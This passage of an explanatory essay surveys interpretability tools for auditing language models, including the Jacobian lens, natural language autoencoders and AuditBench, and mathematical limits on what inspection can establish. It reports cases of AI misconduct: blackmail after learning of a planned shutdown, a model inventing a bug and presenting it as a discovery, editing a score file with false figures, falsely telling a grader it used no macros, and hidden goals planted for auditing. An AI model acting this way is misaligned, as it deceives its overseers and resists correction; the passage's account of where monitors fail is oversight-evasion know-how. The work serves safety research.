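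The descriptions still contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. General themes are right more often than details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring positions are right more often than isolated ones. The researchers learned this by comparing the descriptions with the text, but they have no similar reference for checking descriptions of the model's intentions.

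The tool was also tested on the model from the auditing game. Agents using it could now identify the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, while sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

This is the best result so far for a tool that reads activations on this model, but it depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. The autoencoder that worked was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output from one trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Agents that had no autoencoder and could search only the text from the first training stage also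 did well, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is cheaper and simpler. It produces a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to output, either next or later in the text. The researchers first compute one matrix for each layer:

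J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the vector of activations in that layer at position t in a text, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative records how much each number in the second vector changes when a number in the first changes slightly. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 texts. To read a new vector h, they calculate

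lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn the last layer's vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. For example, suppose h is (2, 1) and J keeps the first number and replaces the second with the sum of both, which gives (2, 3). If the first number is the score for "web" and the second is the score for "spider", then without rescaling, the share for "spider" is e³/(e² + e³), or 73 percent.

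An activation can lead to a word for reasons specific to one text. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels these effects and leaves the activation's general tendency to produce certain words. An older tool, the logit lens, omits J and applies W directly. It works nearly as well in late layers but worse in earlier ones.

In the best-known example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the lens in the middle layers. To test whether the model used it, the researchers exchanged it for "ant":

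c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of V are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each direction in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", h′ contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else in the vector stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 questions that involve an unstated step. The exchange produced the expected new answer in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the unstated concepts took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers. If the first exchange worked only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", both exchanges would take effect in the same layers.

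Independent researchers have partly confirmed the results. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), Neel Nanda describes building a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and considers the core claims replicated. But the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and in the questions with an unstated step, exchanging the answer worked better than exchanging the step. He thinks Qwen's weaker abilities, easy questions or his team's mistakes could explain this.

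The lens can provide good evidence that a model encodes a concept and uses it. It is much worse at ruling out other processes in the model, as the researchers' own experiments show. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which required keeping track of their length. It broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the model had to state the length or do something further with it.

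Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens shows what a model needs for flexible reasoning but misses what the model does routinely. They acknowledge that some kind of misconduct might have become so routine for a model that the lens would miss it too.

The lens is also limited to single entries in the model's vocabulary, so its output depends on which entries the vocabulary has. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model processes, can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and other concepts may have no short name. On ambiguous sentences, Nanda's team found Chinese entries in Qwen that mean "what does this mean". He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies encode something similar, but the lens could not show it as a single entry.

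### The lens on models with known faults

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the lens exposed a model whose training had led it to sabotage code. Other researchers had trained this model on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests in realistic coding exercises. It learned to cheat often and also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to.

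Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 40 ordinary programming requests, such as a request for a function to check credit-card numbers. They made it begin its reply with "I" and applied the lens at that word. The top entries included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". For a comparison model without this training, the top entries were words like "code" and "request". On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of the fault.

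They also applied the lens to earlier versions of the model, and the results make the finding harder to interpret. The suspicious words were already common after the model had trained on the documents about cheating but before it had practised any cheating. Practice made them more common, and later safety training made them somewhat less common. At least part of the signal may therefore come from those documents rather than from an intention to cheat on the current request. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this case because he suspects that this kind of broad misbehaviour is easy to detect anyway.

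He was much more impressed by the result for the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 entries even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens did not find them in either model. Human teams had needed considerable effort to uncover the hidden goal. But the researchers already knew the goal and specifically counted these two words. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among entries such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

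In a separate test, an auditing agent used either the lens or a natural language autoencoder to judge 18 statements about what was going on inside Claude Opus 4.6 in six conversations. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder in four of the conversations, and clearly worse with the lens in the other two. However, the correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder, so the test mainly measured whether the two tools agree.

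### Audits of commercial models

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model works as a company's email assistant. Some of the emails reveal an executive's affair, and others show that the executive plans to shut the model down later that day. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail in this situation, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, as if the model had recognised that the scene was staged.

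Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and fragments of words, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran the test again:

| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that the scene was a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the runs are treated as independent, the first column alone gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate of blackmail was below about 1.7 percent. With the directions removed, the model resorted to blackmail in 7 percent of runs. It still refused in most of these runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

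Nanda finds the removal experiment less convincing than the words in the lens. Removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "test" and "fictional". What a model writes affects what it does next, so the extra blackmail might come from this change in the text rather than from the model failing to recognise the scene as staged. He still expects some real effect, because the unchanged model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

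Anthropic describes its audits in system cards, the reports published with its new models. Most published examples of internal inspection from the 2026 audit of Opus 4.6 concern behaviour already visible in the record of the model's actions. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, then "fake". In another, the model was asked to improve a program's performance score and edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures. In both cases, the lens added evidence about whether the model had blundered or was being deceptive.

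A third case from the audit shows that such evidence can be ambiguous. The investigators gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The lens showed "hiding" before the calculator had returned anything. The word probably came from the model's instructions, which described the calculator's output as hidden from the user, rather than from a plan to deceive. The natural language autoencoder's output referred to deception only at the final answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Circuit tracing supported a more mundane explanation, in which the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that result more than on the calculator's.

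The audit's most solid finding concerns a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the message contained anything Russian. The investigators guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This gave them something close to ground truth for a commercial model, because they could check a prediction drawn from the activations against the training data.

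Anthropic also uses internal inspection to judge how far it can trust its other tests. If a model behaves well only when its activations indicate a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random words in each response and checked whether any referred to an evaluation. At least one did in 4 percent of ordinary programming sessions (two sessions, both about designing evaluations). The rate was above 5 percent in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested.

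The researchers had no record of when the model recognised a test, so they checked the measure indirectly. The measured rate rose when they steered the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they steered away from it. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but not reading a rate of 20 percent as the share of cases in which the model recognised a test. In the blackmail test, the measure gave a lower rate than the model's own written statements did, so it misses some cases.

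The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, also in 2026, found a more worrying example from training. The model was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way of misleading it, although the model had written nothing of the kind. The false line is visible in the script, but the explanation for it rests on descriptions that the researchers say often get details wrong.

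### How far the results carry over

Success with model organisms is encouraging only if real faults are about as easy to find as planted ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A fault that arose gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Nanda makes a similar objection to the result with "reward" and "bias". If a large part of a model's extra training concerns one subject, its activations may reflect that subject all the time, even during arithmetic. The lens would then detect the unusual training whether or not the model had a hidden aim.

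AuditBench partly answers this objection by varying how the researchers planted each behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained with documents and the milder training against confessing. On models trained with conversations and the stricter training, it succeeded in 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points. A tool tested only on the first group would have looked much better than it is. But all 56 models have deliberately planted faults, so even the hardest group may be easier to audit than a model with an accidental fault. It could also be harder in one respect, since the researchers trained these models not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault might admit it.

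The Russian replies show that inspection can find at least some natural faults. But that fault was conspicuous, and the investigators knew which conversations to examine. They would have no such starting point for a hidden goal that had not yet affected anything visible. Nanda expects the lens to raise many false alarms and to be useful mainly for suggesting explanations that an investigator can then test by other means. Gurnee and colleagues also decline to claim that monitoring a model with the lens would be enough to catch a sophisticated plan.

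These limits matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 86.6 percent of such faults, the best AuditBench tool's success rate on the easiest group, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 1.5 percent. If it finds 22.2 percent, the average for the hardest group, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their groups best represents the difficulty of auditing future models, so an auditor with a clean result can't tell which figure to use.

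## Mathematical limits on what inspection can establish

Better tools may catch some of the faults that auditors now miss, but they would not remove the limits that follow from theorems about what a given kind of inspection can establish. Each theorem rests on assumptions, and how much it matters for a real network depends largely on whether those assumptions hold.

### Two circuits for one task

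Suppose a network receives two yes-or-no facts, a and b, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is true. It has four neurons, multiplies their activations by fixed weights and adds up the results:

| Neuron | Has activation 1 when | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least one fact is true | +1 |
| 2 | both facts are true | −1 |
| 3 | a is true and b is not | +1 |
| 4 | b is true and a is not | +1 |

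The network outputs "yes" if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one fact is true and 0 otherwise, so the network is always right.

One investigator deletes neurons 3 and 4, finds that neurons 1 and 2 still give the correct answer on every input, and reports that the network computes "at least one, but not both". Another deletes neurons 1 and 2, gets the same result, and reports that the network computes "a without b, or b without a". Six of the 16 possible subsets of neurons reproduce the network's answers on every input, and the two that the investigators found share no neurons.

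The completeness test that Arora and colleagues used would expose the mistake. With neurons 3 and 4 restored, deleting neurons 1 and 2 changes no answers, so the rest of the network can do the task without them. Without such a test, finding a circuit that can do a task is weak evidence about the rest of the network. A detector might have one circuit that detects tanks and another that detects clouds, either of which is enough to classify the original photographs. Someone who found only the tank circuit would have no evidence that the cloud circuit was absent.

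Even the parts of an explanation may not be unique. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that an autoencoder can copy activations equally well with its concepts mixed together. If s stands for speech and m for music, the numbers s + m and s − m contain the same information as s and m, since half their sum is s and half their difference is m. The autoencoder can copy the activations perfectly using either pair, so its accuracy can't show which pair corresponds to real concepts. Sparse autoencoders narrow the choice, but several sparse descriptions can still score about equally well.

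### Maps that can match any algorithm

Researchers often start with an algorithm and test whether a network carries it out. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common version of this test. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then describes Kristi giving something to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The test works as follows:

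1. The researchers run the network on two sentences and record one layer's activations for each.
2. They apply a reversible map φ to both sets of activations. Some of the resulting numbers are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate step.
3. They copy those numbers from the second sentence into the first, reverse the map and let the network finish.
4. They check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same exchange.

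A program trains φ to make the answers match as often as possible. The score is the share of matches on new sentences.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which means they look for concepts along directions in the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map is allowed, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must always produce different activations in every layer. Each layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The steps of the algorithm must fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task.

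An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. In the four-neuron network, each of the four inputs has its own pattern of activations, so a table can translate every pattern into values for a and b. If only b is true and the investigator switches a to "true", the table returns the pattern for "both true", and the network outputs "no". An algorithm that first stored a and then compared it with b would give the same answer, so this third explanation passes too. In a larger network, a table can likewise match each input's activations to the values the chosen algorithm would have computed, then return activations that lead to the required answer.

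The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and such a map might be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples. In experiments, though, training can find very good ones. In the task with names, flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random, and matched it well to two small trained models that couldn't do the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, flexible maps scored over 80 percent on an untrained network. One algorithm for that task scored only about 50 percent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their maps not being flexible enough.

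Linear maps gave much more sensible results. In the task with names, they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their score tracked the model's success at the task. Simpler nonlinear maps also became sufficient as training went on. The Othello experiments therefore still have some value despite the theorem, because their edits used simple directions and the researchers compared their probes with probes on untrained networks.

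But restricting the map requires an assumption about how the network encodes its concepts. A linear search will miss a shortcut that the network encodes nonlinearly, while a sufficiently flexible search can find a concept that the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. Researchers testing for presence and use can reduce the risk of false findings with controls such as untrained networks. Exclusion remains harder to establish, because a failed linear search gives little evidence about whether the network encodes the shortcut in another way.

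### What a finding needs to carry over to new inputs

Joshi and colleagues use ideas from the study of cause and effect to explain why findings often fail on new inputs. They distinguish three questions, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests: whether certain activations go along with refusal, whether changing them changes how often the model refuses, and whether a particular change would have made it refuse one particular request. As with presence and use, evidence for one question does not answer the next, and a change that increases refusal on the tested prompts may not work against a new way of tricking the model.

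They argue that to say when a finding will carry over, researchers must state exactly what quantity they measured and what changes they made, and work out which rival explanations would have produced the same evidence. If a rival explanation predicts something different on new inputs, researchers need data or an assumption that rules it out, and they must check that any such assumption still holds where people will use the model.

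For example, the sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, a theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts that changed, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers only a mixture of the two. The tank problem has the same cause, but here the theorem specifies which variation the data must contain.

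Some uses don't require complete uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes can tolerate considerable mixing of concepts, and that steering a model may require only the group of directions that contains a concept. Editing one item of knowledge requires separating it from the others. Ruling out a shortcut likewise requires separating it from the intended concept, because otherwise an investigator can't show that only one of them matters.

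A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. This judgement depended on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes", so the result measures loose wording more than false findings. The paper's advice also helps only with rival explanations that researchers have thought of.

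### The cost of searching and checking

Even where a unique explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Research on extracting rules from neural networks was already addressing this problem in the 1990s. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) examines how much computation the extraction requires, and *The truth is in there* (1997) lists the factors that limit rule extraction among the field's main challenges.

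Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies the problem of checking whether a network obeys a given rule on every input. He proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for common types of network and rule, including M-of-N rules. A single input that breaks such a rule refutes it, and anyone can check that input quickly. But no known method can quickly confirm every true rule, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

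The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose the puzzle is to choose true or false for a and b so that three conditions hold: "a or b", "a or not b" and "not a or b". A network can count how many conditions the input meets, subtract 2 and replace a negative result with zero. It outputs 1 only if the input meets all three, as it does when a and b are both true. Adding a fourth condition, "not a or not b", makes the puzzle impossible to solve. If the network now subtracts 3 instead of 2, its output is always below 1. Verifying this is the same task as proving that the puzzle has no solution. There are four cases to try with two variables, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

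"The network never answers 'tank' when there is no tank" is a rule of this kind, if someone can define "tank" precisely. The theorem therefore makes precise an asymmetry found throughout the experiments, where one good example can expose a shortcut but no number of clean tests can rule one out.

Finding circuits can be harder still. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many questions that researchers ask about networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. Here are some of their results, with Wurm's in the last row:

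| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons are active on all the given examples of a concept and on none of the given counterexamples? | Quick |
| For one input, what is a circuit that gives the network's answer, and one neuron it can't do without? | Quick |
| For one input, is there a circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer? | NP-complete |
| Is there a circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
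| Does a given rule hold on every input? | co-NP-complete |

In an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, such as finding the smallest circuit, are probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the network on all possible inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallower or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

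The quick version in the second row explains some of what existing methods find. A program can delete neurons one at a time until the answer changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and the last neuron deleted is one that circuit needs. In the four-neuron network, when only a is true, deleting neurons in the order 1, 2, 3 changes the answer at neuron 3. The program therefore reports neurons 3 and 4, although neuron 4 does nothing on this input. Deleting them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives a circuit containing only neuron 1. Both circuits work, and which one the program finds depends on the arbitrary order of deletion. Neuron 1 alone also gives the wrong answer when both facts are true, so a circuit that is correct for one input can fail on another. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difference between one input and all inputs partly explains why circuits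 that look faithful in tests so often fail elsewhere.

These results broadly match the three claims. It takes little computation to look for a neuron that fits labelled examples of a concept, which bears on presence, or to delete a known part to test whether the network uses it on a given input. It takes far more computation to find the smallest explanation or to get a guarantee for every input, which exclusion requires.

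Asking only about realistic inputs may not make the problem easier. *Hard to Explain* (2024) describes how reasoning about a neural network becomes the main difficulty if that network is used to determine which inputs count as realistic. Using shallower networks is no easy solution either, since *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the fewest features to change to alter an output is already hard for networks with only a few layers.

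The standard reply is that these are worst-case results, and a problem that is hard in general can be easy for nearly every case that arises. Programs that solve logic puzzles can handle many very large ones, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some questions about circuits into such puzzles. Trained networks might also have structure that makes them easier to analyze, as the networks for modular addition did. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think the evidence so far is against it, because methods for finding circuits often give inconsistent or unfaithful results. That evidence is indirect, since the methods might be poor. Researchers are also looking for procedures with guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on automated circuit discovery.

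The reply is weakest when someone has purposely made the network hard to inspect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a deliberately hidden behaviour can be provably infeasible to detect in some kinds of network.

### Questions that some heat maps can't answer

Heat maps avoid the costly search for a circuit, but the resulting picture may not contain the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if the values it gives the features add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output for some reference inputs, such as a black image:

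sum of the values = f(x) − average of f over the reference inputs

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the value it assigns to each feature depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages how much a feature changes the output when features are added in different orders.

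With a single feature and a single reference input, completeness alone fixes the value. Suppose x is the brightness of a hospital tag, the reference is 0 and the image has x = 1. The method must then report f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between:

| Output f(x) | Value reported at x = 1 | Does a slight change in x alter the output? |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Yes |
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then constant at 1 | 1 | No |
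| 0 for every x | 0 | No |
| The absolute value of 2x − 1 | 0 | Yes |

Neither a value of 1 nor a value of 0 shows whether the network responds to small changes in the tag. The value does correctly show what would happen if the tag became completely black, but even this isn't guaranteed when many features affect one another.

The general theorem concerns how the output responds to a feature within a chosen range around the input. It assumes that some reference inputs lie outside that range and that the networks under consideration can represent functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary networks can. Suppose an investigator uses only the reported values to decide whether a network responds to a feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of correctly flagging any network that responds, and specificity the lowest chance of correctly clearing any network that doesn't. Then

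specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so the investigator has no guarantee of doing better than chance. The proof uses the same idea as the table. It constructs two networks that differ in the way the investigator cares about but get the same value.

People do read the values this way in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Their theorem shows that this inference is invalid without further assumptions.

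They also addressed the objection that the problem networks might be rare. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the value gave the wrong direction for the local effect between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at identifying which features the output responded to and whether increasing a feature would raise the output. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they don't show how well a person can spot a large tag in a heat map.

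The plain gradient is not complete, and it reliably shows only whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again many times. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar when they cut the tag out of the horse photographs. Such tests provide good evidence that the network uses a feature someone has already named, but they don't suggest features that nobody had thought of, which was the main attraction of heat maps.

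### When a network's concepts change

In the cases so far, an investigator could in principle look for the intended concept. Soares describes a case in which it disappears from the system's model of the world. Programmers want a machine to produce diamond. They give it an atomic model of physics and label possible outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model.

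The machine later develops a better theory, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool now finds no carbon atoms. The machine therefore assigns zero value to every outcome that fits the new theory, so its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that the old theory is true and indivisible carbon atoms exist somewhere.

A person would say that carbon atoms are still there, as nuclei with six protons and their electrons. Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of getting a machine to make this connection (an ontology is the set of things a theory says exist). He suggests the machine might work out again what the original labels referred to whenever its theory improves, but thinks making this precise requires new ideas about how a system can describe the world at several levels at once. This matters for inspection because a probe for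 carbon could work perfectly on the early machine and detect nothing, or the wrong thing, in the later one.

### A reporter that repeats what people would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People can watch the predicted video, but a thief might take the diamond and put a convincing picture in front of the camera. The predictor may still represent the fact that the diamond is gone, since it had to model the theft to predict the video.

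The researchers would like to train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The labels come from people, so the training examples are cases in which people can tell what happened. At least two kinds of reporter fit these examples:

| What happens | What the camera shows | A reporter that translates what the predictor knows | A reporter that gives the answer a person would believe |
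|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last row separates them, and it covers cases where people don't know the right answer. If the researchers include such cases and label them by watching the video, they will reward the wrong reporter. Adding more examples of the first two kinds doesn't help, as with the tank photographs.

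Christiano, Cotra and Xu tested each proposal by trying to describe a plausible situation in which it would fail. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The predictor already encodes the diamond's location, so a translator might only have to find that information and report it. The other reporter has to predict what a person would conclude from the video, which seems to require a model of human reasoning. On this view, penalising complexity should favour the translator.

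The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts differ greatly from ours. It might have no simple equivalent of "diamond", just as the machine in Soares's example had no basic object called a carbon atom. A translator would need a long list of rules connecting its concepts to ours, and the list would grow as the predictor became more sophisticated. Human reasoning would not become more complicated along with the predictor, so beyond some point imitating a person's beliefs could be simpler than translating, and the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

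This counterexample is an argument rather than a theorem, and nobody knows whether real systems reach that point. But the weaker problem, that the training examples fit both reporters, arises even with simple concepts. Probes meant to detect truth have already learned to detect other things that fit their training signal. Newer tools that answer questions about a model's activations are also reporters, and researchers can rarely check their answers about hidden intentions.

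A general solution still seemed distant in 2026. By then the Alignment Research Center was working on the more basic task of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights.

### The argument from shared concepts

The most hopeful reply is that good predictors may have to learn much the same concepts as people. Trees, wheels and faces are useful for predicting many different things, so any system that learns from enough of the world might learn those concepts too. This idea is often called the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is right, a short translation will usually exist, and investigators can consider only simple maps without missing much.

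Some evidence supports this. Seven language models trained on Othello encoded the board in similar ways, and AlphaZero encoded many concepts that chess players use, without training on human games. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps become sufficient during training, which there would be no obvious reason to expect if networks encoded things arbitrarily.

Other results count against the hypothesis. Networks that added numbers perfectly used different algorithms, and networks that multiplied permutations learned different families of matrices depending on the random seed. Liu and colleagues' networks encoded either ellipses or forces, depending on how many past positions they could use. These results don't refute the hypothesis, because they come from small networks with narrow tasks and the hypothesis is mainly about systems that learn from broad experience. But they show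 that accurate prediction alone does not determine which concepts a network will encode. The evidence from board games has the same limitation, because a game offers few sensible alternatives to the concepts players already use.

Shared concepts would make networks easier to read and would weaken the counterexample about reporters, but they would not by themselves show that a network had learned the intended concept. A network could encode only concepts that everyone recognises and still base its answer on the wrong one. For example, it could detect clouds instead of tanks, or the hospital that took an X-ray instead of pneumonia.
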